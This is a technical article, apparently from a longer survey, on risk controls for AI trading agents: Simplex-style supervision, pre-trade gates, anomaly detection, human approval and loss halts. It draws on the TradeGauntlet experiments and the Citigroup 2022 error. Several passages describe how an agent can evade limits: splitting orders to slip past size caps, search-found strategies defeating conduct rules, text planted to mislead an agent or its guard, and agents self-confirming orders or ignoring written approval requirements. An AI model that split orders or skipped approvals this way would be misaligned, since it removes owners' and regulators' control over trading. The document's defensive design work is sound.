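The drawdown is (W_max − W) / W_max, where W is the account's current value and W_max is the highest value it has reached. If the account peaked at $11,000 and is now worth $9,800, the drawdown is 10.9%, and a halt set at 10% would have fired. The code also rejects orders that rely on old data or involve contracts outside an approved list. It sends the remaining orders as fill-or-kill, which the venue must fill at once or cancel, so there are no resting orders to clean up after a halt.

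The evidence that this layer improves trading is modest. In a replay of 58 archived forecasts, betting $10 on each lost 10.7% of the money staked. Raven-Agent's filters reduced the loss to 4.7% at the same stake, and adding its own bet sizing produced a gain of 15.9%. The uncertainty ranges for the two $10 strategies overlap heavily. The replay did not test the stop-loss, because it held every position until the event was decided or, if the event remained undecided, valued the position at a fixed date.

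### The simple controller behind the complex one

Engineers of aircraft and industrial plants have long used a similar division of labour. In the Simplex architecture, from the late 1990s, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler baseline controller can take over. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, engineers certify in advance that the baseline can keep the system within a safe region. They don't have to prove anything about the advanced controller, so it can be as complex as its designers like.

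A decision module chooses between the advanced controller and the baseline. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which applies the idea to neural networks, the module switches to the baseline when the advanced controller proposes an unrecoverable action. Such an action would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the baseline might no longer be able to keep the system safe. The switch therefore happens before the system leaves the safe region.

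*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to certify the baseline in advance by adding checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

In trading, the language model would be the advanced controller, the order gateway the decision module, and a short program that cancels orders and reduces positions the baseline. Before accepting an order, the gateway would ask whether the baseline could still get out within the loss limit:

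loss so far + position after the order × assumed worst price move + cost of exit ≤ loss limit

Suppose a $20,000 account with a $1,000 loss limit has already lost $400, the price could fall 4% before the baseline exits the position, and the exit costs $40. An order that brings the position to $12,000 passes because the worst-case total loss is $920. One that brings it to $16,000 fails because that loss would be $1,080. A simple rule that halts trading only after a $1,000 loss would have accepted both orders.

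The 4% assumption is the weak point. Physics limits how far an aircraft can move in a second, but a share price can drop 30% overnight, and there may be no buyers when the baseline tries to sell. Simplex can therefore guarantee that a trader's losses stay within the limit only if the assumption holds. It is much more reliable when it blocks new orders, since that does not require anyone to trade.

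Researchers disagree about how readily Simplex carries over to language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it as the layer that supervises such systems while they run. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the transfer an open problem, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. This is less of a problem for trading as long as the limits are on money and positions, which the gateway can measure however the agent reasoned.

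### Errors that simple rules miss

Some mistakes break no numerical limit. An agent may confuse two companies with similar names, or buy tobacco shares for a customer who asked it not to. If the order is small and the stock is on the approved list, the order passes all five of Raven-Agent's limits. A second model that compares the order with the customer's instructions might detect the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that a separately trained detector would help. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a separate guard model cut the success rate of attacks by 40–44% compared with an agent policing itself, and it rejected fewer legitimate requests. Nandi and colleagues found something similar with a learned detector that was not a language model. They used a search program to find ways of splitting orders that evaded the fixed conduct rules. The detector caught all 2,400 evasive sessions they tested,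 but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker.

A model should be able to trigger a halt but never prevent one. Suppose a fixed rule catches 70% of real problems, a guard model catches 50%, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 85% if either can halt the agent, but only 35% if both have to agree. Even if their errors are not independent, adding a guard that can only trigger halts won't cause the system to miss a problem that the rule alone would have caught.

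*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a related split for agents that change cloud systems. The check on what a change means is still probabilistic, but a gate enforces a fixed procedure for admitting the change.

Adding a guard model causes more false halts. If the rule fires wrongly on 1% of trading days and the guard on 5%, an owner who uses both can expect about 15 days with a false halt a year, compared with two or three from the rule alone. An outsider could also plant text to set off the guard and keep an agent out of the market. A guard model's alarm should therefore lead to a freeze that a person reviews, with protective stop-losses left in place, rather than an automatic sale of all positions.

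### Rules with bad data

External rules can also act on false information. A frozen price feed can hide a loss, and a single wrong price can show a loss that never happened. Wang and Saxena recommend that stop-losses use data from the broker or exchange rather than figures a model has extracted from text. Broker and exchange data are harder for outsiders to falsify than a news story, though someone with enough money can still move the price of a thinly traded stock.

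Correct data can also mislead. Kalshi contracts often have a gap of 2 to 5 cents between the buying and selling price. An agent that buys at 50 cents when it could sell for only 48 has an immediate paper loss of 4%. A stop-loss set at 3% of cost would close the position at once if it used the selling price. Using the midpoint of 49 cents, it would show a 2% loss and leave the position open, but it would understate the cost of exiting.

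Sometimes the rule isn't running. From August 13 to 25, 2026, a configuration flag at Hygentra disabled the engine's stop-losses and profit-taking exits. The people who configure a control can disable it even when it sits outside the model, so somebody has to test regularly that it still works.

When data are missing or contradictory, the gateway can fail closed, which means blocking new orders by default. It should be slower to sell than to block, because a completed sale is usually final. If the price feed turns out to have been wrong, the owner can lift a block and has lost at most some opportunities.

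## Checks on each order before it reaches the market

A gateway that fails closed blocks every order when it fails. In normal operation, it has to reject bad orders and let good ones through. The pre-trade gate does this by checking each order individually against a reference price and a record of the account's positions and open orders. A rejection does not stop the agent, which can send another order a second later.

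A kill switch is much blunter than a check on each order, since it acts on a whole agent, account or firm. Surveillance searches orders and trades that have already reached the market for suspicious patterns. Suppose an agent means to buy 40 shares but orders 4,000. A check with a 100-share limit would reject the order. Without that check, surveillance might flag the purchase and a kill switch would prevent the next one, but the account would still own 4,000 shares.

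An AI agent probably still needs a kill switch even if the trader, broker and exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls, although FIA suggests that the switch may then be redundant. Pre-trade controls accept any order within their limits, however foolish, and do not withdraw an order that they have already accepted.

### The standard checks

The first five checks below come from *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European rules on algorithmic trading. FIA describes the other two as industry practice.

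| Check | Rejects an order if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Its price is too far from a reference price | A bad trade at a fair price |
| Maximum order value | It is worth too much money | Many small orders |
| Maximum order volume | It contains too many shares or contracts | Many small orders |
| Message limit | The agent has sent too many messages in a set period | One very large order |
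| Repeated-execution throttle | The strategy has already run a set number of times without a person stepping in | A large mistake made once |
| Position cap | The position could become too large | Losses from repeated trading within the cap |
| Self-match prevention | It would trade against the account's own resting order | A match with the same owner's order in another account |

A price collar blocks orders priced too far from a reference price. If a share trades at $40 and the collar is 5%, the gateway rejects an order to buy at more than $42. A market order has no price, so a collar can protect it only if the gateway first turns it into a limit order. The reference price also has to be current, because in a fast market an old one can make the gateway reject sensible orders, including an order to sell a losing position.

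*Value and volume.* Each of these limits can stop orders that the other allows. If a faulty feed shows the $40 share at $4, a $5,000 value limit allows an order for 1,250 shares, which would really cost $50,000. A 200-share volume limit stops that order, but by itself it would allow an order for $120,000 of a $600 share. FIA also recommends checking the data directly, for example by how long ago it was updated or how far a price is from an average, and blocking orders while someone investigates an odd value.

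*Message limit.* New orders, changes and cancellations all count towards the message limit, but FIA advises that a message throttle should never reject a cancellation. A language model that decides every few minutes will rarely reach the limit, so the check is more useful against a loop in the program that carries out the model's orders.

A *repeated-execution throttle* disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it. FIA wants the trading firm to choose the number, because a broker or exchange can't know how often a given strategy should trade.

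*Self-match prevention* stops a trader's buy and sell orders from executing against each other. Traders can deliberately trade with themselves to make a market look busier than it is, which rules generally prohibit. An agent can also trade with itself by accident if it sends an order without checking for its own resting orders. FIA wants exchanges to let customers choose whether the system cancels the old order, the new one or both, or reduces their size.

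Any of these limits can keep an account in a position it should exit. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August on a practice account, with real prices but no real money. Its gate limits the value of each order and the number of trades per day. The value limits never block an order that closes an options position, but the daily limit still applies, so an agent that had used up its trades could be unable to close the position. Exempting exits from the daily limit, or reserving a few trades for them, would remove the problem.

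Options orders also need a limit on the maximum loss. Selling an uncovered put brings money in, so the cash value of the order is almost no guide to what the seller could lose. In their review of options agents, Wang and Saxena found that only 4 of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before the trade. One small open-source project avoids part of the risk by sending each spread to the broker as a single order, so that the option being sold cannot trade without the one that protects it.

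### Limits that never apply

If a check never rejects an order, the agent may be behaving well or the check may be broken. In AllPath, one strategy was supposed to stop adding to its Nvidia holding at 12% of the account. Somebody had entered the cap as 12, but the software recorded a holding of 20% as 0.2, so every possible position was below the cap. The agent's own nightly review found the mistake, and the owner approved the correction.

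Wang and Saxena found a different failure in the software that the brokerage Webull provides for AI agents. The software contains limits on order value and quantity, but the code that checks options orders never applies them. Only three of the eight broker interfaces they examined enforce any pre-trade limit outside the model. A gap in a broker's interface matters more than one in a hobbyist's project, because the interface serves every customer who switches it on.

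Language models can introduce errors when they write the limits. Xia and colleagues note that some prototypes use a model to translate a written policy into executable rules, which adds randomness to a layer that should be predictable. The obvious remedy is to translate the policy once, have a person check the result, and run the same code every day.

FIA recommends that a system refuse all orders in any instrument that has no size limit. In its 2026 guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, expects firms to test their limits before use and count how often each one fires. If a limit has never fired, a firm has good reason to send an oversized order through a test connection and see whether the gateway stops it.

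### One order of 60 lots or six of 10

An agent can defeat the purpose of a limit on order size by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Nandi and colleagues illustrate this in TradeGauntlet, their market simulator, which normally has 10 lots (standard trading units) on offer at each of the best prices. Its basic gate rejects any order for more than 20 lots, twice that amount. The gate blocks a single order for 60 lots but lets the same 60 lots through as six orders of 10 at the same price, because it checks each order separately.

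A cumulative limit adds the new order to what is already waiting on that side of the market:

lots already resting + lots in the new order ≤ 20

The first two orders bring the total to 10 and then 20. The third would bring it to 30, so the gate rejects it.

This formula covers only resting orders. Once an order fills, it drops out of the total, so the agent could keep buying 10 lots at a time all day. A position cap prevents this if it counts both the shares held and the orders that could still add to them, as FIA recommends. Large parent orders need a third total. ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to the parent as well as to each child order, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. Knight Capital's router failed in this way when it sent child orders for parents that were already full.

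If the gateway counts an order only after the venue acknowledges it, an agent could send all six before the first acknowledgement arrives. *Resilience of Trading Systems* therefore requires firms to include every order in the calculation as soon as they send it. By the same logic, when the agent tries to cancel an order, the gateway should keep counting it until the venue confirms the cancellation.

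### What the gates did in TradeGauntlet

TradeGauntlet is the most direct test so far of how such gates affect trading by language models. It simulates a market in one instrument, with one account under test. The underlying price moves by at most one tick, the smallest price step, every 30 seconds. The simulation fixes random events in advance, so the same session can run with and without a gate.

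Nandi and colleagues ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the available prices, its open orders, its fills and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. In half of the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker and could hold no more than 30 lots, long or short. Some prompts contained a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

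They tested two gates:

- The per-order gate rejects an order that is larger than 20 lots, that would match the account's own resting order, or that would put its orders at a third price level on one side.
- The aggregate gate makes the same checks and adds the 20-lot limit on all resting orders on one side.

Even the sessions without a gate had a basic limit on the total position. Haiku tried both gates, Sonnet only the aggregate one.

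Neither model broke a conduct rule in the buying task. As market makers, both sometimes traded with themselves, which was the only kind of violation in the study. The table gives Sonnet's results. Fills are the average number of lots it both bought and sold in a session.

| Prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
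| With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The gate guarantees the zeros, so they don't show whether the model learned to follow the rules. Sonnet kept submitting self-matching orders, and the gate rejected 16 of them. Anyone judging an agent by its record therefore needs a log of every order it submitted, including those that never reached the market.

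Sonnet traded 15% less under the aggregate gate, or 3.2 fewer lots per session, averaged over both prompts. Of the 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on price levels, 16 from self-match prevention and only 9 from the cumulative limit.

Rejection counts are only a rough guide to lost trades, though. In another of their tests, with a scripted market maker, size limits caused nearly three times as many rejections as a throttle on frequent cancellations. But in a related test, removing only the throttle restored almost all of the lost volume. Measuring how much trading Sonnet loses to the price-level rule would require rerunning the sessions without it.

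The reminder did not detectably reduce Sonnet's fills, but it reduced Haiku's by 2.8 lots per session. Haiku had traded with itself in only 3 of 240 ungated sessions. The reminder also seems to have made Haiku's replies less reliable. In market making, 45 of 360 sessions with the reminder contained a reply that the simulator could not read, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues left those sessions out of their comparisons, which may have distorted the result for Haiku somewhat.

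How tight a limit is can matter more than whether it exists. With the cumulative limit at 20 lots, scripts that gradually worked through a large order lost almost nothing. At 10 lots, one of them completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and the larger market makers could hardly trade.

Strategies found by search got around the study's conduct rules, so the gates are better seen as protection against an agent's mistakes than against someone determined to evade them. The study tested two models from one company in short sessions of a simple market, so the 15% is not a reliable estimate of what a gate would cost in real trading.

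### Orders that are unusual but break no limit

An anomaly gate scores how unusual an order is and blocks it if the score is too high. A simple version compares the order's size with the agent's history:

score = (order size − average size) / standard deviation

If an agent's orders average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $300, an order for $2,500 is 5 standard deviations above the average. It would pass a $5,000 value limit, but an anomaly gate set at 4 standard deviations would block it. A better gate would also check whether the agent has traded this stock before, or whether it has just sold what it now wants to buy.

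Bad orders are rare, which is a problem for anomaly gates. Suppose a firm's agents send 10,000 orders a day, 5 of them bad, and its anomaly gate catches 90% of the bad orders but wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Good orders | About 100 | About 9,895 | 9,995 |

About 96% of the blocks are mistakes. Catching more of the bad orders would barely lower that share, because even if the gate caught all five bad orders, about 95% of its blocks would still be mistakes. For half of its blocks to be correct, the gate would have to block only about one good order in 2,200.

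A gate with such a poor record is still worth having if the 4.5 bad orders it stops would have cost more than the 100 false blocks. For that, a bad order has to cost at least 22 times as much as a false block. If a false block costs $10 in missed opportunity, the threshold is about $220. The cost of a bad order here includes only damage that the standard checks would not have prevented.

The calculation treats each order as a separate event, but in practice errors tend to cluster. Five bad orders may all come from one fault, in which case the gate may catch all of them or none. False blocks also cluster, on days when surprising news makes almost every order unusual. Those are often the days when getting out of a position is most urgent, so an anomaly gate should not hold up orders that only reduce a position.

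A low average rate can hide a high rate of false alarms for one trader. TradeGauntlet's learned detector flagged only 3% of legitimate sessions overall, but it flagged 15% of the large market maker's sessions and none from the other four scripts. Similarly, most of a gate's false blocks could fall on an agent with an unusual but sensible strategy.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block gives a warning and lets an authorised person proceed. Under ESMA's guidance, a block does not count as hard if a trader can override it. Traders may not avoid a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, and changing the limit requires a review involving risk and compliance staff. Soft blocks use the same kinds of limit at lower levels. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order.

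Hard blocks suit limits that almost no legitimate order would exceed, such as the total value of the account. An anomaly score is usually better as a soft block, because most orders are legitimate and a person can release the many good ones it flags.

The reviewer's attention is also limited. Checking about 105 warnings a day at two minutes each would take three and a half hours, and only one warning in 23 would be right. People who see that many false warnings start to click through them. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode a batch of warnings and sent a mistaken order that set off a brief crash in European shares. A firm may do better with a higher threshold that catches fewer bad orders but gives the reviewer only ten warnings a day.

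When an AI agent places the order, the warning has to go to a person, not back to the agent. The gateway should hold the order and let it lapse if nobody answers.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues against letting a second language model make the final decision on an order, because its answers depend partly on chance. The paper proposes that an order should go through only with a proof, checked by the software Lean, that the order obeys the rules. For a simple size limit, such a proof gives the same answer as comparing two numbers. Formal proofs look more useful where many rules interact and a programmer could easily overlook a combination.

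### After a rejection

An agent should learn why the gateway rejected its order, or it may send the same one again. Wang and colleagues point out that fixed rules make this easy, because each rejection has a reason that someone can audit later. The agent may then drop the idea, cancel one of its own resting orders to make room, submit a smaller order or ask a person. It should not be able to change the limit or send the order through another broker.

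A smaller order and slicing can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the limit is 250 shares and the agent wants 400. It complies if it buys 250 and stops, but if it then orders another 150, it has split the original order to get around the limit. If the gateway applies the 250-share limit to the running total for that decision as well as to each order, it can block the second order without having to infer the agent's intentions.

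An error is different from a rejection. During a 2.5-hour outage, AllPath's software tried and failed 18 times to close options positions after a program it depended on had disappeared. The related shares had already been sold. Retrying was reasonable because the orders would have reduced risk, but the owner needed a clear message that the connection was broken. Zhang also describes the opposite mistake, in which AllPath treated a failure as a success. The broker's reply was marked successful but had no order number, and AllPath recorded the order as submitted. This used up five single-use trading rules on trades that never took place. The owner noticed by reading the log. After a reply like that, an agent should treat the order's status as unknown and check with the broker before doing anything else.

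One rejected order usually means that the gate is working, but several in a row suggest that either the agent or the gate is wrong, and a person should review either case. ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for repeated blocks, with possible responses ranging from stopping one algorithm in one instrument to using the kill switch.

A simple rule would put an agent into reduce-only mode after three rejections in a day. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of good orders and the agent sends 20 a day, it will have at least one false block on about 18% of days and three or more on only 0.1%, or about once in four years of trading. This again assumes that the errors are independent, but a price collar stuck on yesterday's price could reject three good orders in a minute. One falsely blocked order that is retried twice could also produce three rejections, so the rule should count repeated attempts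 at the same order once and limit the number of retries separately.

Whether a rejection triggers a halt should also depend on the reason for it. Most of Sonnet's rejections were for using one price level too many, which hardly justifies a halt. An attempt to trade a forbidden instrument, or an order for 100 times the usual size, could justify one the first time it happens.

Automatic lockouts that lift by themselves can severely disrupt legitimate trading. TradeGauntlet's throttle rejects new orders when an account has cancelled more than 90% of its recent ones. In hour-long sessions with the aggregate gate and this throttle, a scripted market maker could resume after each lockout but soon triggered another. It traded 74 lots on average, compared with 301 when neither control was active.

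## Human approval, veto and override

A soft block leaves the decision to a person, who may be asleep, busy or too hasty. Many brokers promise that the customer stays in control of an agent, but they mean different things by it. A useful way to compare these arrangements is by what happens to an order if nobody responds.

| Arrangement | The person's role | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | Releases or rejects each order before it reaches the market | No order goes out |
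| Approval of exceptions | Releases or rejects only the orders that a rule picks out | Held orders lapse, and the rest go out |
| Veto window | Can cancel an order during a fixed delay | The order goes out after the delay |
| Supervision with a stop button | Watches the trading and can halt the agent | The agent keeps trading |

Suppose the agent with the $20,000 account decides at 11:00 to buy 400 shares at $40, while its owner is on a plane until evening. If the agent needs approval for every order, the account is unchanged when the owner lands. If it needs approval only above $5,000, this $16,000 order waits, but smaller ones go ahead. With a ten-minute veto window, the agent buys at 11:10. With only a stop button, it buys at 11:00 and can keep trading all day.

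Some orders should go through even if the owner doesn't respond. An unanswered request to buy usually costs only a missed gain, while an unanswered request to sell a falling stock can cost much more. It therefore makes sense to require approval for orders that enlarge a position and to use a veto window for orders that shrink it, so that they proceed unless the owner objects in time. However, a fake headline may lead the agent to sell everything, and the sale would go through if the owner was away. A cap on how much the agent may sell in a day without approval would limit the damage.

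The person should also approve the parent order, not the child orders it is split into. Someone who sees one order for 40,000 shares can judge whether that is too many, but each of forty child orders for 1,000 shares may look harmless.

### What a review costs

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per order can handle 120 an hour, or 780 in a US trading day of 390 minutes. Queues form well before that ceiling. If orders arrive at random and review times vary randomly around 30 seconds, the average time from submission to decision is, in hours:

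average wait = 1 / (orders the reviewer can handle per hour − orders arriving per hour)

The wait is one minute at 60 orders an hour, five minutes at 108 (90% of capacity), and ten minutes at 114.

The price moves in the meantime. If price changes are independent from one minute to the next, the typical move grows with the square root of the wait:

typical move = daily volatility × √(wait / length of the trading day)

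For a stock with 2% daily volatility, a five-minute wait gives 2% × √(5/390), or about 0.23%.

| Wait | Typical price move | On a $16,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.07% | $11 |
| 5 minutes | 0.23% | $36 |
| 1 hour | 0.78% | $126 |
| 1 trading day | 2% | $320 |
| 5 trading days | 4.5% | $716 |

The price can move either way while an order waits for approval, so waiting costs nothing on average if the agent has no skill at predicting prices. But waiting hurts an agent that is right about fresh news, because the price tends to move before the order goes out. A limit order stops the agent from overpaying, but the owner then misses many of the purchases the agent got right and still makes the ones it got wrong. The gateway should repeat its checks after the person approves, since both the price and the account may have changed.

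For a firm, the reviewer's time is the larger problem. In the earlier example, 5 of 10,000 daily orders are bad. Reviewing them all would keep 13 people busy. If they caught half of the bad orders, each catch would take 4,000 reviews, or 33 hours of work. At $60 an hour, that is $2,000 per catch, so reviewing every order pays only if the bad orders that get past the automatic checks cost more than $2,000 on average.

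Most retail customers have far fewer orders to review. Finder, a consumer finance site, cites Robinhood figures of about 200,000 agentic accounts and more than $1.6 billion traded since May, or about $8,000 per account. If the average order were $400, the average account would have placed 20 orders, which would take ten minutes in total to review. Some customers trade much more than this, but for most customers, saving time is a weak reason to turn approvals off.

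### Citigroup's basket of May 2, 2022

Citigroup's mistaken order of 2022 was a human error, but it went through soft blocks, hard blocks, a final confirmation and two monitoring teams. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority each reconstructed it in a *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. At 8:54 a.m., the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. One unit of the index cost about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

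The trader checked the size in only one field, which showed the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software had used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and picked the override without scrolling down. One soft warning was about the value of the whole basket, which was far above its $100 million limit, but the warning did not show that value because of the same missing data. A final confirmation box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

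| Stage | Effect | Value still able to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 orders | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | Reject 58 orders | $196 billion |
| Entry to the execution system | 7 more orders fail | $189 billion |
| Controls during execution | Suspend 242 orders | $24.6 billion |
| Trader cancels at 9:10:30 | $1.4 billion already sold | None |

The hard blocks rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed over half of the basket by value, but an order for $1.9 billion in one stock could still pass. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one in London, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident. One of the controls that suspended orders during execution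 was also too loose. It stopped trading in a stock only after the price moved 15%, because staff had raised the threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it.

Supervision failed too. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team e-mailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

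The trader found the mistake at 9:07 by looking at the desk's overall position. It should have been about $1.1 billion long but was $800 million short, and the short position was growing quickly. Cancelling took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. If the selling ran at an even pace, the desk would have sold about $350 million more in that time.

The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares outside the UK, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% reduction for settling.

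The pop-up had a separate line for each limit a stock exceeded, so a bigger mistake produced a longer, less readable list. Reading 711 lines at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes. A single line comparing the basket's size with the desk's usual size would have been more useful. But the final box showed the total in one line, and the trader clicked through that too. Making the trader type the total, similar to the retyping ESMA recommends for soft blocks, might have worked better than an OK button, and a hard block would have been safer still.

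The missing price feed disabled both the trader's check and the soft warning about the total. When the system cannot calculate an order's value, the soft warning should become a hard block until the data return.

Citigroup had already lost money through badly organised alerts. According to the PRA, in May 2018 an exchange rejected two matching orders to buy and sell 3.5 million shares. Staff saw the rejected purchase and resent part of it, but did not notice the rejected sale until after the closing auction. Their monitoring tool did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, and staff worked through the list in sequence. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million.

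Someone reviewing an AI agent's order has one advantage over the Citigroup trader because they didn't make the mistake themselves. But the trader knew what the total should be, while a customer who has told an agent to "invest in clean energy" may have no figure in mind to check an order against.

### What brokers let customers approve

Seven US brokers run their own servers for connecting outside agents. Inskip (2026) tested them for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* and ranked them by what each broker itself enforces, because customers can change models at any time.

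At Interactive Brokers and Webull, the agent normally only prepares an order. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* explains that customers review and submit every order unless they have signed up for autonomous trading. A draft that Inskip tested was set to expire after seven days. By then the price may easily have moved 4% or 5%, so the customer should update an old draft before submitting it. An agent using Webull's hosted server can create or revoke an instruction, but the customer has to confirm it in Webull's app or desktop program.

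Webull also offers a server that runs on the customer's computer and lets the agent place, modify and cancel orders itself, so a customer who connects this way can lose the confirmation step. Inskip found default limits of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order on this server, but Wang and Saxena found that Webull's agent software never applied its limits to options.

In October, Interactive Brokers added a version that trades without approval of each order. The agent works in a separate partition that the customer funds with cash, and it cannot borrow or sell short. To qualify, a customer must approve at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks or complete a 12-question test. In early November, Inskip listed only the ten trades as a requirement. The test is a weaker requirement because it covers only what the customer knows, while reviewing ten trades also shows the customer how the agent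 behaves.

Approvals are on by default for Robinhood's built-in agents, according to the company's *Put institutional power to work*. Inskip found them off by default for outside agents, and Robinhood was still introducing the setting for them. Robinhood gives outside agents a tool to simulate an order and get warnings before placing it, but the agent itself calls the tool. Without approvals, the customer can only supervise, through a notification after each trade and a button to disconnect the agent.

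Some confirmations do not need a person. As described earlier, an agent at tastytrade can obtain and redeem its own confirmation token. tastytrade's *MCP Server* explains that the token lasts 60 seconds and works only for the exact order in the trial run, so an agent cannot test an order for one share and then use the token to buy a thousand. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* tells agents that trading with real money requires explicit human approval, but an agent can ignore a written instruction.

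Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, requires approval for every live order, but its approval prompt appears only if the customer's AI application can display it. If it can't, the order goes ahead once the model marks it as acknowledged. Kraken advises customers in that situation to rely on the application's own approval prompt. Customers can also turn off the approval step when they start the server.

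The AI application adds another layer of permissions. *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026) describes Claude's settings for Interactive Brokers accounts, which let a customer permit, prohibit or always allow each kind of access. "Always allow" is fairly harmless for reading balances or drafting orders. But if the connection can place orders and the broker has no approval step of its own, "always allow" means the customer only supervises trading instead of approving every order.

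Limits matter only if they are lower than what the agent could otherwise spend. For example, tastytrade's default cap of $50,000 per order would never affect a $20,000 account that does not borrow. The agent should also be unable to change the limits. NinjaTrader's *Safety & Disclosures*, written for customers of a futures trading platform, lists changing risk settings as something an agent can do with the right permissions.

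As with Robinhood's disconnect button, revoking an agent's access at Interactive Brokers does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders. Autonomous agents there can place only orders that expire at the end of the day, so any order left open after revocation lapses by then.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Inskip ranked Interactive Brokers first partly because she would rather have an AI mistake end in a deleted draft than a filled order. Human approval can also catch mistakes that break no numerical limit, such as an order for the wrong company. If a planted headline leads a model to propose a purchase, a person must still approve the order in the brokerage app.

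One of her own tests shows what a good review involves. She told Claude that she expected an oil fund, then trading at about $128, to reach $140 within two weeks. Claude drafted an options trade that bought the right to buy the fund at $130 and sold the right to buy it at $140. It chose options expiring on August 21 over ones expiring on August 14, partly because they were more actively traded and partly because the extra week seemed to cost nothing. The first reason was sensible, but the second was wrong. If the fund reached $140 on August 13, the later trade would be worth about $6.30 a share and the earlier one about $8.30, a difference of $200 per contract.

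Inskip, who has 15 years of experience in brokerage and trading strategy, noticed the error. The draft had the right fund, the right direction and a limit close to the market price, so a customer who checked only those would probably have approved it. People who use an agent because they do not understand options are poorly qualified to review its options trades.

A reviewer can also be misled by whatever misled the agent. If the agent proposes a purchase based on a fake press release, and the approval screen shows the agent's summary of that release, the purchase will look reasonable. The screen should take the price, the order's value and the resulting position from the broker, and show the agent's reasons separately.

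The main reason to expect approval to become a formality is that almost every order is fine. If 5 orders in 10,000 are bad, or 1 in 2,000, a reviewer working at full speed sees a bad one about every two and a half days. The owner of an agent that places 20 orders a day sees one every 100 trading days. Somebody who has approved 1,999 good orders has little reason to study the next. Approval then takes time and delays the trade, but prevents very little. It also doesn't shift responsibility, since Robinhood and tastytrade hold customers responsible for their agents' trades whether or not anyone approved them.

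A broker's documentation can show that a confirmation step exists, but not how often customers use it to catch a bad order. A firm can measure this by adding fake bad orders to the queue and blocking them from reaching the market. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate is probably between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but the test would still reveal a reviewer who approves everything. The fakes also make bad orders more common, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking.

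For a busy firm, approval of exceptions is usually the better choice. With the anomaly gate from the earlier example, a person would review about 105 orders a day instead of 10,000 and still see 4.5 of the 5 bad ones on average. If reviewers catch 60% of the bad orders they see, they would stop 3 a day by reviewing everything and 2.7 by reviewing only the exceptions. The bad orders that the gate misses go out unreviewed, so the firm still needs hard limits on order size and total position.

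A retail customer with a few orders a week can reasonably approve every one, especially while the agent is new. Once orders become too frequent to read properly, the customer would do better to set a low hard limit and review only large or unusual ones.

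## Halts triggered by drift and losses

Drift is a lasting change in the market data, the agent's behaviour or its results, compared with a reference period. A person who approves orders one at a time can miss drift that is spread over hundreds of them. For example, if an agent's average order grows by 1% each trading day, it rises from $1,000 to about $1,400 in seven weeks, but no single order looks strange. A drift halt stops trading when the change is too large or persistent to look like chance. A loss halt stops trading once the account has lost a set amount, whatever the reason.

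Making a trigger more sensitive halts faulty agents sooner but also halts sound agents more often. For some drift statistics, the size of this tradeoff is known, at least when the data meet the statistic's assumptions.

### What can drift

| What drifts | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Input data | Volatility, trading volume, gap between buying and selling prices, share of missing or stale data |
| Link between signals and returns | How often prices move as the agent predicted |
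| Behaviour | Order size, turnover, instruments, leverage, share held in cash, stated reasons |
| Model version | Model identifier, prompt, settings, answers to a fixed set of test cases |
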